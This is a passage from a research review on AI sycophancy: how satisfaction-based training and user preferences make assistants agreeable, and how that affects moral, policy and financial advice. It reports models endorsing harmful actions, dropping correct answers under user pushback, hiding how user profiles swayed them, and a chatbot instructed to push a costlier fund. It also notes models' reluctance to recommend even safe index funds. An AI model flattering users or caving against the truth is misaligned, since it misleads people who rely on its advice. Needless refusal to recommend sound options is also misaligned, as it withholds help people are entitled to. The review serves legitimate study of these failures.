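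That 59% is close to the 60% in the earlier Bradley–Terry illustration, in which training turned a modest preference into a near certainty. In the illustration, however, the pleasing answer was false, whereas in the real data the preference for agreement was often strongest where the user was right. Where the user was wrong about a moral or personal matter, raters on Chatbot Arena, a public website for comparing models, clearly favoured the more agreeable response, but raters in a project designed to capture diverse values slightly favoured the less agreeable one. Who rates the responses, and what the company asks them to judge, may therefore matter as much as the decision to use ratings.

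Sharma and colleagues also tested a reward model that Anthropic had used to train Claude 2, a commercial assistant. They generated many answers to each question and kept the one that the reward model scored highest. When they chose from more answers, some forms of sycophancy increased and others decreased. The selected answers were less truthful than those selected when the same reward model scored each answer as if the user had explicitly asked for the truth. So the reward model sometimes favoured agreement over truth, but not consistently.

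Bhattacharjee and colleagues also ran a small training experiment, with AI judges in place of human raters. They picked values that might encourage sycophancy, such as supportiveness and social harmony, and trained a small model under instructions that either emphasised or suppressed each value. Emphasising them raised unwarranted agreement by about 3 percentage points. Randomly chosen values raised it in some cases and lowered it in others. Without any training, placing a profile of the user before the question raised unwarranted agreement by 7 points across 14 models.

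Three points is far less than the rise of more than 50 points in false claims among the shopping chatbots. Those chatbots were rewarded only for satisfaction, and their customers couldn't check the answers. The shopping experiment shows that rewarding satisfaction can make advice worse, but its numbers don't predict how much worse a commercial assistant's advice would get, because the assistant's other rewards may limit the effect. Those rewards work best on questions whose answers can be checked, such as whether a computer program runs. Advice on whether to sell shares in a crash or change careers is much harder to check, so satisfaction could influence it more.

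## Randomised experiments on how users respond to agreeable AI

Training on satisfaction makes an assistant more agreeable only if users reward agreement. Researchers can test whether they do by randomly assigning people to more or less agreeable assistants and comparing their ratings, their willingness to return and, in some experiments, their decisions. The results depend heavily on what the agreeable assistant is compared with. Someone who prefers it to an assistant that tells her she behaved badly might not prefer it to the one she already uses. Its advice can also be worse than a frank expert's but better than no advice.

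Almost all of these experiments measure agreement. A few also included questions about whether people felt understood or felt better afterwards, which is closer to reassurance, but none reported whether anyone worried less.

### Whether AI agrees more than people do

*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) compared 11 AI models with human advice. The first dataset contained 3,027 requests for personal advice that Reddit users or newspaper-style columnists had already answered. The second contained 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. The researchers chose only posts where the community had said yes. In the third, people described doing something harmful or dishonest, such as faking a signature, and the models endorsed 47% of these actions.

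Overall, the models affirmed what users had done 49% more often than people did. This appears to be a difference in percentage points, because people endorsed none of the chosen Reddit posts, and a percentage increase from zero can't be calculated. On the general questions, people endorsed the user's action 39% of the time. These rates count only answers that clearly took a side. For a typical model, less than a third of its answers to the general questions did so. An earlier version of the paper, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), reports the same pattern when the other answers are counted in different ways.

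In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations*, Maier, Wong and colleagues (2026) object that Reddit users tend to be argumentative, so almost any adviser could look agreeable by comparison. In their experiment, participants entered a lottery for £97 and decided how much they would give to a malaria charity if they won. Before deciding, some had a live conversation with ChatGPT-5.5, some had one with another participant, and others had none. Even with this comparison group, the AI affirmed the person's plan in 87% of conversations, compared with 47% for human advisers. However, the human advisers were strangers who had no clients to keep.

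The AI also seems to have adapted its advice to the person it was talking to. When Maier and colleagues asked it directly how to divide the money, it gave the full £97 to charity all 20 times. In conversations where it suggested a donation, it suggested an average of about £37, almost the same as the human advisers' £36.

Participants rated the AI as more trustworthy than the human advisers and rated its advice as better. Agreement may explain little of this, because the AI wrote about eight times as many words and gave more facts and reasons. Average donations were £26 after talking to the AI, £28 after talking to a person and £30 with no advice, and these differences could be due to chance.

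### Approval compared with disapproval

Cheng and colleagues then ran three experiments with 2,405 people. In two of them, participants imagined being in one of four conflicts taken from Reddit and read a reply that either took their side or said they were in the wrong. In the third, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their past with one of two versions of GPT-4o. The researchers instructed one version to treat the user's actions as "reasonable, justified, and morally acceptable", and the other to treat them as unreasonable, unjustified and morally unacceptable.

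People who discussed their own conflicts with the approving AI rated themselves as more in the right, by about one point on a seven-point scale, and were about half a point less willing to apologise or make amends. They also trusted the AI more, rated its answers as better, and rated their likelihood of using it again 13% higher. In messages to the other person in the conflict, 50% of participants apologised or admitted fault after approving advice, compared with 75% after critical advice.

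The comparison group used an AI that condemned them. Nobody established who had been right in the real conflicts, so this AI would have told even a blameless person that she had behaved badly. Some of the people who felt more in the right may have been correct. The experiment shows that an AI's verdict can change how people judge themselves and that they prefer approval to condemnation, but not that the approving AI left them with worse judgement than an ordinary assistant or no advice would have.

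Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that they had no neutral comparison, and explain that people often took neutral replies as approval. They also checked that their approving AI endorsed users about as often as commercial assistants do. The result is therefore a fair warning to any company considering a much harsher assistant.

Comparing sycophantic AI with a neutral AI seems to matter. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, which shares two authors with the *Science* paper by Cheng and colleagues, includes an experiment in which 1,099 people discussed conflicts with either a sycophantic or a neutral AI. After one conversation, the sycophantic AI's users did not blame the other person more, or consider that person's perspective less, than the neutral AI's users did. Cheng and colleagues measured different outcomes, so both results can be right. But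 the condemning AI may have caused much of the difference in the earlier experiments by making its users feel guilty.

Cheng and colleagues also tested tone separately from agreement by rewriting some replies to sound warm and informal. The warmer tone had no clear effect on how right people felt, how willing they were to make amends, or how they rated the advice. Tone therefore seems to have mattered much less than agreement. But these participants read a single reply about an imaginary conflict, so they had little need for comfort.

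### Comparing with the assistant people already have

In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, Naveed and Fain compared three versions of GPT-5.4-mini with a *baseline model*, which had no instruction to be more or less agreeable. One version was told to put accuracy first, one was mildly sycophantic and one was strongly sycophantic.

The researchers first asked each version factual questions while a simulated user kept arguing for another answer. The accuracy-first version ended with the right answer 81.9% of the time, compared with 59.6% for the baseline model, 44.7% for the mildly sycophantic version and 8.7% for the strongly sycophantic one. All four scored between 53% and 54% on a general knowledge test without any pressure, so the instructions had changed how readily the assistant gave in without affecting its general knowledge.

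Next, 200 people each discussed three policy questions, such as whether a four-day week should become standard, with one of the four versions. Average satisfaction on a five-point scale was 3.76 with the accuracy-first version and 4.41 with the baseline model. People also found the accuracy-first version less respectful and less trustworthy. Neither sycophantic version earned significantly better ratings than the baseline model, and people didn't exchange more messages with them. But only about 50 people used each version, so Naveed and Fain could have missed a small preference for extra flattery.

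The policy questions had no correct answer, so these users weren't choosing wrong answers over right ones. They may have disliked being contradicted, or just the way the assistant did it, since the instructions changed both. They were about equally likely to change their opinions whichever version they talked to. They lost confidence in their opinion in 13.9% of discussions with the accuracy-first version, compared with 3.6% with the baseline model, which could be harmful or healthy. In a separate experiment, 198 people used the assistants' feedback to revise emails, and the finished emails were about equally good whichever assistant they used. Users clearly preferred the baseline model to the accuracy-first version, but there is no sign that this preference harmed them in these tasks.

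### Comparing with no AI at all

Conlon and Schwardmann provide the main evidence against the claim that agreeable AI makes decisions worse. In March 2026 they gave about 1,500 Americans ten decisions each, from a set of 30 compiled by earlier researchers. The decisions included dividing money between a savings account and a share fund, estimating a tax bill, and choosing how much to give a stranger. Most of them affected what participants were paid. Participants first said which way they were leaning, then talked to a baseline AI, talked to a more sycophantic one, or went straight to the decision.

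The baseline AI was sycophantic, in that 62% of the points it raised supported the user's leaning. Yet people who leaned in opposite directions made more similar choices after talking to it, when they should have ended up further apart if they had taken this support at face value. Without AI, the two groups' choices differed by 1.03 standard deviations (a measure of how much people's choices typically vary). After talking to the baseline AI, people who leaned towards a higher number chose 0.11 standard deviations lower and people who leaned towards a lower one chose 0.10 higher, so the gap shrank by about 0.22, or roughly a fifth.

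Moving closer together isn't always an improvement, since two people can agree because the AI has misled them both. The better evidence comes from the seven of the 30 tasks that had a correct answer. In those, talking to the baseline AI improved accuracy by 0.12 standard deviations, which is a small gain. People also became more confident that they had chosen well, even in tasks with no correct answer. This confidence is the closest the experiment comes to measuring reassurance, and it was at least partly justified in the tasks with a correct answer.

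Conlon and Schwardmann told the more sycophantic AI to help users "feel confident in the way they're leaning", an instruction to reassure as well as agree. The share of supporting points rose to 77%. This AI also stated fewer facts and gave the right answer less often. It brought the two groups only 0.03 standard deviations closer, which is indistinguishable from no effect. The extra sycophancy therefore removed most of the convergence, but it didn't leave people further apart than they would have been without AI.

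Conlon and Schwardmann surveyed 249 researchers in economics, psychology, computer science and related fields, and 82.3% predicted that talking to a sycophantic AI would push people apart, the opposite of the main result. Only 10% predicted convergence as large as even the experiment's lower estimate of 0.13, which scores three of the tasks differently to match the survey's wording. The survey drew attention to sycophancy before asking for predictions, which may have made the experts more pessimistic.

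The most likely explanation for the convergence is that even a slanted adviser supplies useful information. People with opposing leanings moved closer together when the AI stated more facts or, in tasks with a correct answer, mentioned a number close to the correct one. Users may also have allowed for some slant, as Conlon and Schwardmann's theoretical model assumes. The researchers found no sign that flattery made criticism easier to accept, which counts against the idea that an assistant has to please people before they will listen. These patterns are only correlations, because the researchers didn't randomly vary the individual facts or compliments.

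### When the user is wrong

An agreeable assistant can do more damage when the user starts with a mistaken idea. In *Invisible Saboteurs*, Bo, Kazemitabaar and colleagues (2025) had 24 students each repair two faulty machine-learning programs, using a different chatbot for each. Another AI used the correct solutions to help identify the student's misconceptions, and both chatbots received a description of them. One chatbot corrected the misconceptions and the other endorsed them.

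Students did significantly worse with the agreeable chatbot and were less likely to abandon their mistaken beliefs. But they rated the two chatbots as equally helpful, reliable and enjoyable, and most noticed no difference. The more critical chatbot had help from an answer key, which an ordinary assistant wouldn't have. The experiment was also very small, but it shows that users may not rate an agreeable assistant lower for bad advice, even if they don't prefer it.

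This is compatible with Conlon and Schwardmann's finding, because people can do better with a sycophantic assistant than alone and still do much worse than with one that corrects them.

### Whether users want more sycophancy

After each conversation, Conlon and Schwardmann asked users how useful and enjoyable it had been, and whether they wanted the same chatbot for a later decision. To encourage honest answers, they honoured this choice for a random 1% of participants. Users rated the more sycophantic AI 0.07 points less useful and 0.03 points less enjoyable than the baseline AI on five-point scales. They were also 1.5 percentage points less likely to want it again, although that difference could be due to chance. The differences between GPT-5.2 and the older GPT-4o were roughly three to four times as large, in the newer model's favour.

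To check whether companies are making their models more sycophantic, Conlon and Schwardmann sent 60 standard opening messages, one for each leaning in each decision, to 102 other models from 17 companies. Every model raised more points in favour of the user's leaning than against it. Almost three-quarters were less sycophantic than the baseline AI, and all were less sycophantic than the more sycophantic version. They found no clear trend in sycophancy since 2024.

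The 102-model test is good evidence that the experiment's baseline AI wasn't unusually frank, but it covers only the first reply to a question about an economic decision. It would miss a model that starts out balanced but shifts toward the user's view when the user argues, as Naveed and Fain's baseline model often did. It would also miss a model that had become more soothing without offering more arguments for the user's side.

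Conlon and Schwardmann found no sign that people seek AI advice mainly where it is most likely to mislead them. Participants were more eager to consult the AI on complex tasks and tasks with a correct answer, and less eager on moral ones. Those who used AI at least weekly in their own lives converged more than others, so regular users didn't seem especially easy to sway.

### When agreement comes with compliments

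One reason more sycophancy might not please users is that it starts to look fake. Sun and Wang (2025), in *Be Friendly, Not Friends*, had 224 people discuss self-driving cars with one of four chatbots. Each chatbot either adopted the user's opinion or kept presenting both sides, and either complimented the user or didn't.

When the chatbot complimented users, they rated it less genuine if it also adopted their opinion (3.55 out of 7) than if it kept presenting both sides (4.03). Without compliments, they rated it more genuine if it adopted their opinion (4.09) than if it kept presenting both sides (3.71). The University of Florida's *How does AI sycophancy affect user trust?* describes this pattern as people sensing that the chatbot was trying too hard to please.

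The effect on trust is less certain. Sun and Wang conclude that agreement combined with compliments reduces trust, but they infer this from people trusting a chatbot less when it seemed less genuine. Compliments also raised trust by making the chatbot seem more like a person, and agreement raised it by making users less irritated. Users barely noticed the compliments, rating how warm and complimentary the chatbot was at an average of 4.97 with them and 4.81 without. The experiment is a reason to doubt that flattery always works, but it doesn't show how much flattery is too much.

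### Three weeks of personal advice

The longest experiment comes closest to measuring reassurance. In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, 1,364 people either used no AI or discussed personal problems with a sycophantic, neutral or challenging one in 12 sessions over three weeks. The researchers chose topics where approval could do harm, such as neglecting sleep or ending a friendship. The neutral AI was blander than an ordinary assistant because a second step removed any validating language from its answers.

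Users of the sycophantic AI felt more understood than users of the neutral one. They also felt better after the conversations, found them more helpful, and were more inclined to follow the advice. The feeling of being understood grew over the three weeks, even though the AI remembered nothing from one session to the next. But users of the sycophantic AI became no more certain of their views than the others, and their general emotional wellbeing was no better.

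By the end, people who used the sycophantic AI only slightly preferred asking friends and family for personal advice over asking the AI. Their preference was 0.37 points smaller on a seven-point scale than that of people who used the neutral AI. They were also slightly less satisfied with their real-world social interactions (5.51 compared with 5.70 out of 7), though they spent just as much time with others. The experiment didn't test whether they made worse decisions.

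In a separate test, 500 people tried all three kinds of AI and chose the one they would most like to keep talking to. The sycophantic AI was chosen by 54.6%. People who chose it tended to say it understood them best, but they were no more likely than others to say it gave the most useful advice. An ordinary assistant wasn't among the options, so the result shows a preference for sycophancy over neutrality and challenge, but doesn't show whether people want more sycophancy than they already get.

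### Are today's assistants agreeable enough?

The results conflict less when arranged by what the researchers compared.

| More agreeable AI | Compared with | Users' preference | Judgement or decisions with the more agreeable AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approving (Cheng and colleagues) | Condemning AI | Approving | Surer they were right, less willing to make amends |
| Baseline (Naveed and Fain) | Accuracy-first AI | Baseline | No clear difference in writing quality |
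| Agrees with mistakes (Bo and colleagues) | AI that corrects mistakes | No difference | Worse |
| Strongly sycophantic (Naveed and Fain) | Baseline AI | No clear difference | No clear difference in writing quality |
| More sycophantic (Conlon and Schwardmann) | Baseline AI | Baseline, slightly | Less convergence |

Today's assistants may already be about as agreeable as users want, which would explain most of these findings, since people would then dislike both a blunter assistant and a more flattering one. Conlon and Schwardmann suggest something similar. If they are right, competition for satisfied users would keep sycophancy near its present level rather than increase it.

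The evidence that users dislike bluntness is much stronger than the evidence that they dislike extra sycophancy. Putting accuracy first lowered satisfaction with Naveed and Fain's assistant by about 0.64 points after statistical adjustment, while extra sycophancy lowered the usefulness rating of Conlon and Schwardmann's by only 0.07 points. Both studies used five-point scales, but the questions and tasks differed, so the comparison is rough. However, Naveed and Fain tested both directions in one experiment and found a clear drop in satisfaction for the franker version and none for the more flattering ones. Satisfaction seems to rise with agreeableness and then level off, with at most a slight decline.

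A company that relies on user ratings has less protection against sycophancy if ratings level off as the assistant becomes more sycophantic than if they peak and then fall. Lower ratings would discourage the company from making the assistant franker, but ratings would do little to stop the assistant from becoming more sycophantic for some other reason, such as a flaw in the reward model.

It is also unclear what users dislike about the blunter assistants. One condemned users, another differed from the agreeable version in manner as well as in willingness to disagree, and a third had all its validating language removed. Users may not mind an assistant that disagrees only when they are wrong and is otherwise as friendly as usual. Bo and colleagues designed their correcting chatbot to work this way, and students rated it as highly as the agreeable one. But only 24 students took part, and they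 were repairing programs, where correction may hurt less than in personal matters. Sun and Wang's experiment also offers some support, since people found a chatbot that complimented them but kept presenting both sides about as genuine as one that agreed without compliments. But in Cheng and colleagues' experiment, a warmer tone didn't significantly improve people's ratings of critical advice.

Averages can also hide large differences in what users prefer. In the three-way test, 54.6% of people chose the sycophantic AI, and the rest chose one of the other two. An assistant that adapts to each user could become more sycophantic for those who reward sycophancy, even if the average user wants no change. The training experiments by Williams and colleagues showed that a model can learn to do this for a small minority of users.

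People's preferences may also change as they get used to their assistants. To test this, researchers would have to give people a more sycophantic assistant than today's for several months and then let them switch back. The three-week experiment came closest, but it had no ordinary assistant for comparison, and it paid people to complete every session, so their attendance is weak evidence of whether they would have come back by choice. Cheng and colleagues asked only whether people intended to return, and Conlon and Schwardmann asked only about one more conversation.

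None of these researchers specifically recruited anxious people, who have the most to gain from reassurance and might value an agreeable assistant far more than the average participant. The stakes were also low. Most participants were deciding about a few dollars, a small chance of winning £97, or a conflict that was already over. Conlon and Schwardmann's participants had little to fear from the answer, which made it easier for them to find a flattering chatbot slightly less useful.

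The 63-year-old investor, whose life savings are at stake, wants to sell everything. An assistant that agreed with her would support selling, while one that tried to calm her might encourage her to stay invested. Either could make her feel better, and these experiments don't show which she would rate more highly.

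## Tests of AI advice about money

*Money Doctors* predicts that some investors will return to an adviser who makes them feel comfortable, even if the advice is worse. Takayanagi, Izumi and colleagues (2025) found a similar pattern with AI in *Are Generative AI Agents Effective Personalized Financial Advisors?* People ranked investments less well after talking to a cheerful AI adviser than a careful one, but were more willing to use the cheerful one again. The study was small, and most later research on AI financial advice tests agreement or the quality of the advice, not comfort.

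### A cheerful adviser and a careful one

Each participant played an investor from a short story, such as a cautious person who wants regular dividends. In the first stage, the AI asked questions to find out what this investor wanted. In the second, the participant discussed four companies with the AI, one at a time, and then ranked their shares by how much they wanted to buy them. A financial expert had scored each share from 0 to 3 for how many of the investor's three main preferences it met. Takayanagi and colleagues judged the advice by the correlation between the participant's ranking and the expert's, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relationship.

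Both advisers ran on Llama 3.1 8B, a small model that Meta released in 2024. One was instructed to be extroverted and agreeable, and the other to be conscientious and reserved.

| | Extroverted adviser | Conscientious adviser | Could the gap be chance? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation with the expert's ranking | 0.12 | 0.26 | No test reported |
| Willingness to use the adviser (1 to 7) | 5.46 | 4.88 | Unlikely (p = 0.005) |
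| Overall satisfaction (1 to 7) | 5.58 | 5.27 | Yes (p = 0.18) |
| Emotional trust (1 to 7) | 5.15 | 5.04 | Yes (p = 0.60) |

According to the abstract, users were more satisfied with the extroverted adviser and trusted it more emotionally. Only the difference in willingness to use it is convincing. Emotional trust differed clearly only among people whose preferences both advisers had understood (5.24 compared with 4.71), and the averages imply that this group contained 17 of the roughly 30 participants. The gap in the quality of the rankings is also uncertain. With four shares, swapping two adjacent ones in an otherwise perfect ranking lowers the correlation by 0.2, so the gap of 0.14 amounts to less than one such swap per person.

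The extroverted adviser used more positive words and fewer negative or uncertain ones, and it tended to overlook serious drawbacks, which is close to false reassurance. But its instructions also made it low in conscientiousness, so it may have given worse advice because of carelessness rather than cheerfulness. The study measured emotional trust by asking participants whether they felt "content about relying on this advisor", which isn't the same as feeling less worried. Participants were also playing the role of someone else, so their own savings weren't at stake.

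Another part of the study gives better evidence that users can't judge the advice. It compared a generic adviser with one that used information about the investor from the first stage. The generic adviser's users had a correlation of 0.11 with the expert. The personalised adviser's users had a correlation of 0.48 when it had correctly identified most of the investor's preferences, but −0.23 when it hadn't, so the latter group seem to have done worse than those who got generic advice. Participants nevertheless rated the two advisers about equally on every question but one of the seven, which asked how well the adviser provided financial knowledge.

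### Real bank customers

Comfort can also help people use good advice. *My Advisor, Her AI and Me* (Yang, Bauer and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment run with a large German savings bank, in which customers who visited a branch received money to invest in personal loans. After a first decision, each customer got a recommendation and could change their mind. Some heard that the recommendation came from an AI, and others that a banker and an AI had produced it together. A third group heard only about the banker, even though the banker had again used the AI.

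Bankers changed some of the AI's recommendations without making them better or worse on average. But customers followed the advice more closely when a banker was involved, especially for riskier loans, and earned more as a result. Knowing that the banker had used an AI made no significant difference. In another online experiment, Yang and colleagues found that people followed the banker's advice mainly because they trusted it emotionally, and found no evidence that they thought it was better.

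This study is the closest that research on AI financial advice comes to testing reassurance with real customers, but a customer can trust a banker and still worry about the loan. The AI was a model built to judge loans, not a chatbot that might have learned to please people. Human contact helped these customers because the advice was sound, and it would presumably have made unsound advice more persuasive too.

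### When the investor argues back

*Large Language Models Outperform Humans in Fraud Detection* (Powdthavee, 2026) tested whether AI models would tone down their warnings about fraud when an investor was enthusiastic, as Powdthavee expected. The experiment used seven models and 12 investments, ranging from ordinary index funds to obvious frauds. In half of the 3,360 conversations, the investor was already keen to invest.

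The models' warnings about fraudulent investments were no weaker when the investor was keen than when the investor was neutral, averaging 4.64 and 4.57 respectively on a scale from 0 to 5. No model endorsed a fraud in its first answer. When 1,201 members of the public played the adviser, they endorsed frauds 13% to 14% of the time.

The investor then argued back, for example by claiming to have done the research. GPT-4o mini's warnings weakened by 2.33 points, while those of the Claude and Gemini models became slightly stronger. Models switched to endorsing a fraud in only 9 of 3,350 replies. But they endorsed the safest investments, such as an S&P 500 index fund, only 44% of the time, compared with 78% for the human advisers. Some of their resistance to fraud may therefore reflect a general reluctance to recommend anything. The human advisers were laypeople, so the experiment doesn't show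 that AI is better than a professional.

Frauds have warning signs that a model can learn to recognise. *The Price of Agreement* (Zhao, Balagopalan and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models on less obvious matters, using questions about companies' official filings. In one test, the user said that the model's answer was wrong and asked it to try again. In a second, the user also proposed a wrong answer. In a third, the researchers invented beliefs and past behaviour for the user that pointed towards a wrong answer, and put them either in the question or in the result of a tool that the model used to look up information about the user.

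The table shows the percentage of correct answers for five of the models on the simpler of two sets of questions.

| Model | No pressure | User says the answer is wrong | User proposes a wrong answer | Preferences in the question | Preferences from a tool |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 87 | 91 | 87 | 49 | 79 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 89 | 83 | 69 | 55 | 73 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 87 | 72 | 45 | 45 or 62 | 61 |
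| Gemini 3 Pro | 83 | 71 | 71 | 24 | 39 |
| DeepSeek 3.2 | 79 | 72 | 66 | 32 | 33 |

(The paper gives two different figures for Claude Sonnet 4.5 with preferences in the question.)

Open disagreement hardly affected GPT-5.2, but it reduced the accuracy of Claude Sonnet 4.5 by almost half when the user proposed a wrong answer. Preferences lowered most models' accuracy more than disagreement did. Neutral information about the user had little effect, so the extra text did not cause the drop. On harder questions, where the models had to find the documents themselves, preferences in the question lowered GPT-5.2's score from 67% to 52% but left Claude Opus 4.5's unchanged at about 65%.

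Users would have had trouble noticing the influence. On the simpler questions that included preferences, more than half of each model's wrong answers did not mention the preferences' effect. Zhao and colleagues also had a second AI try to remove the preferences before the main model saw them. This raised Gemini 3 Pro's score from 24% to 61%, still well below its original 83%.

An assistant that remembers its users could therefore be more sycophantic than it appears in a test with a single argumentative user. But the researchers designed each set of preferences to conflict with the right answer, and real preferences would conflict with it less often. The questions also had factual answers that shouldn't depend on who was asking. A saver's preferences, in contrast, should affect the advice she gets, so it is harder to say when they have affected it too much.

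### Taking the client at her word

Bhattacharjee and colleagues give an invented example of flattery about money. A user plans to borrow $50,000 to buy cryptocurrency, and the model raises a concern. The user replies that he has done his research and only wants help finding a good interest rate. The model drops its concern, tells him he has clearly thought it through, and suggests lenders, although nothing he said makes the plan safer.

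A model can also give unsuitable advice by relying too heavily on something the client has said, even if it never changes its answer or praises anyone. Ross and Lo (2026), in *One Size Fits None*, had four GPT models build portfolios for 1,000 invented clients from a list of 20 investments. They fitted simpler statistical models to the recommendations to see which client characteristics predicted them. For most of the GPT models, the client's stated risk tolerance accounted for 57% to 88% of the predictive weight. Age and the time until the client needed the money mattered much less, and income hardly mattered.

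Ross and Lo summarise this with a concentration score,

C = s₁² + s₂² + … + s_k²,

where each s is one characteristic's share of the predictive weight. Ten equally important characteristics would give a score of 0.1, and a single decisive one would give 1. GPT-4o's recommendations for shares scored 0.78, which is about what they would score if one characteristic carried 88% of the weight. The newer GPT-5.4 spread the weight more evenly. Web search made GPT-4o less dependent on a single characteristic when it recommended cash, but more dependent on one when it recommended shares.

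Risk tolerance is how much risk someone is willing to take. Suitable advice also depends on how much risk they can afford. Suppose the 63-year-old called herself an aggressive investor after several good years in the market. A model that relied mainly on this description would put most of her savings in shares, as it would for an aggressive 30-year-old. But she has only two years to recover from a crash, while the 30-year-old has decades. A test for sycophancy might miss this error, because an adviser is supposed to consider the client's attitude to risk.

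A client's stated attitude to risk is also unreliable. *Same Person, Different Advice* (Bakshi, Bose and colleagues, 2026) used a survey that asked American households the same question about risk in 2007 and 2009. Between the two years, 41% of the answers changed. The researchers gave seven recent models, including Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol, the details of 800 of these households twice, altering only the answer about risk. For households whose answer had changed, the recommended share of savings in stocks moved by 24 to 35 percentage points, depending on the model. Repeating a request with identical details moved it by only 0.6 to 4.2 points.

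Some people had probably changed their minds, since the 2008 crash came between the two surveys. But the models' advice varied about as much in a smaller group who answered six months apart with no crisis in between. Bakshi and colleagues use a standard formula from psychological testing to estimate how much a changed answer should count:

λ = (ρ − R²)/(1 − R²).

Here ρ, the correlation between people's answers on the two occasions, was 0.47. R², the share of the variation in answers that an adviser could predict from facts such as age and wealth, was 0.21. This makes λ about 0.33, so when someone's answer moves by one step, the best estimate of their real attitude moves by only a third of a step. Discounting the answers accordingly would shrink the swings in advice by a factor of 2.4 to 3.3. The calculation assumes that the advice a model gives when told that an answer is very reliable is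 the advice it would give if the person's real attitude were known.

Fear can change an investor's answer about how much risk she will take. If she says during a sell-off that she won't take any, the models will recommend, on average, putting only about 4% of her savings in stocks. At the lowest point of a more detailed risk scale, GPT-6.1 Sol and Gemini 3.8 Flash recommended no stocks for any of 100 households, whatever their age or wealth. A money doctor would try to keep a frightened investor invested, but these models would give advice that matches her fear, which could leave her with too little growth for a long retirement.

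When warned that the answer was unreliable, the models recommended 22% in stocks even for the most cautious clients, which may be too much for someone who really can't bear a loss. Asking clients to confirm their answer before giving advice worked better in a scripted test. When the client corrected a mistaken answer, the average swing fell from 33.5 points to 1.9, and when the client confirmed a real change, the advice still reflected it. Real clients might not correct themselves so readily, especially if they are still frightened.

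### What people would gain by following the advice

*AI Financial Advice* (Choukhmane, de Silva and colleagues, 2026) provides the most favourable evidence. The researchers asked 1,000 Americans to describe their finances and write their own requests for advice on spending and investing. GPT-5.2 answered the requests, and a second model turned its answers into amounts to spend, save and invest. The researchers then simulated people who followed the advice every year from age 22, with realistic pay rises, job losses and market returns. Each year, they gave every simulated person a request written by a participant in similar circumstances, updated with the simulated person's own figures.

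A third of the real respondents owned no shares, and more than a fifth in every age group had less than $10,000 in savings and investments. Almost everyone who followed the advice would have more than $10,000 by age 30 and would own shares, mostly through diversified funds. They would also reduce the proportion of their money held in shares from about age 45. These choices broadly match the recommendations of economic theory. A single round of advice would have a much smaller effect, raising the proportion of people who own shares by about 5 to 10 percentage points. Gemini 3 Flash and the newer GPT-5.6 Terra gave similar advice.

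The advice was weaker in its details. It often used round numbers, and it told people who had lost their jobs to cut their spending by about half even when they had savings to draw on. It also rarely told people to rebalance. If someone has 60% of her money in shares and share prices double, shares become 75% of her portfolio, and the AI would usually leave them at that level. She could then be taking more risk than she intended just before a crash.

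The AI recommended things that many respondents weren't doing, so it evidently doesn't just endorse people's existing habits. When a request mentioned the wider economy, usually because of fears about inflation or a recession, GPT-5.2 didn't simply reassure the user but recommended saving about 4 percentage points more of income and holding about 2 points less in stocks. Choukhmane and colleagues didn't have users argue with the advice, so their results don't show whether the AI would have changed it under pressure.

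They also separated what people ask for from what the model supplies. Men got recommendations to hold more shares than women did, which could be because they wrote different requests or because the model treated them differently. The researchers took requests that didn't reveal the writer's gender and randomly added "I am a man" or "I am a woman". They then estimated

change in recommended share of stocks = −0.96 × (a woman wrote it) − 0.54 × (the label says "woman"),

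measured in percentage points and compared with a man's request labelled as a man's. (This leaves out adjustments for age, income and employment.) The total gap is 1.5 points. About two-thirds comes from what women and men write, and the rest comes from the model giving different advice in response to the same words.

The larger part may not be sycophancy. Men mentioned stocks more often, while women more often mentioned debt and safe savings accounts. Recommending more shares to someone who asks about shares could be sensible tailoring, or it could reinforce a preference that a good adviser would question. The method can't distinguish between these because it doesn't establish what each person should have done.

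Ross and Lo, and Bakshi and colleagues, reached less favourable conclusions about AI advice partly because they always told the model the client's risk tolerance. Only about 40% of the people who wrote their own investment requests mentioned risk preferences. An assistant may therefore give fairly standard advice to someone who asks a general question, but change that advice sharply once she describes herself as cautious or adventurous.

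### From recommendations to portfolios

In *Do People Follow AI Advice?* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, 2026), 400 South Korean employees divided an imaginary pension among 11 investments, with a bonus that depended on performance. Each then saw either an aggressive or a cautious AI recommendation and could revise their choice. The two groups' final portfolios differed by about 37% as much as the recommendations did. The aggressive advice raised the risk and expected return of people's portfolios, but it had no detectable effect on expected return per unit of risk. Adding a short explanation didn't make people follow the advice more closely. The recommendations came from 2024 models, and participants didn't converse with them.

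A chatbot that argues for a financial product can change what people choose. In an experiment by Greubel, Guhling and Herweg (2026), in *AI Persuasion and Financial-Decision Making*, participants chose between two funds that tracked the same imaginary index but charged different fees, so one was certain to leave them with more money. A chatbot promoting the better fund raised the proportion who chose it by 23.6 percentage points, compared with no advice. When it promoted the worse fund, the proportion choosing the better one fell by 29.3 points. The chatbot was just as influential when participants knew that it came from a bank with a financial interest in their choice. Human advisers who earned a commission were less persuasive. Because the chatbot was instructed to promote a particular fund, the experiment measured persuasion, not agreement or reassurance. It still shows that many people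 can't tell when a chatbot's financial advice is bad, even when they could find the better choice with arithmetic.

None of these studies measured whether the advice made people less anxious, and none followed chatbot users' savings long enough to measure long-run returns. Records of real portfolios come mainly from specialised services. Choi and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Rossi and Utkus, in which automated investment management improved clients' diversification and risk-adjusted returns. Choukhmane and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Moss, Wegner and Zechman of customers of an AI-powered investment adviser. The customers acted on its recommendations, and those who intervened more had worse risk-adjusted returns, though they may have differed in other ways.

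A registered trial, *Leveraging Technology to Enhance Access to Financial Advice*, randomly assigns financial planners to work with or without AI and tests consumers' demand for advice. Its researchers planned to recruit about 1,000 planners and 2,000 consumers, but in November 2026 they widened their search because they hadn't found enough planners.

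## Tests of AI advice about health and careers

Health advice is easier to score than financial advice because doctors can often agree on how urgently a patient needs care. An assistant that had drifted towards false reassurance would tend to tell sick people that they could wait. In the best-known test of a consumer health assistant, the assistant did this in about half of its answers about emergencies, but it also sent most people with minor complaints to a doctor. That test measured accuracy, and most other medical studies measure accuracy or agreement. However, in a large British trial covering both health and careers, people reported how anxious they felt before and after talking to an AI.

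### Too calm about asthma, too worried about haemorrhoids

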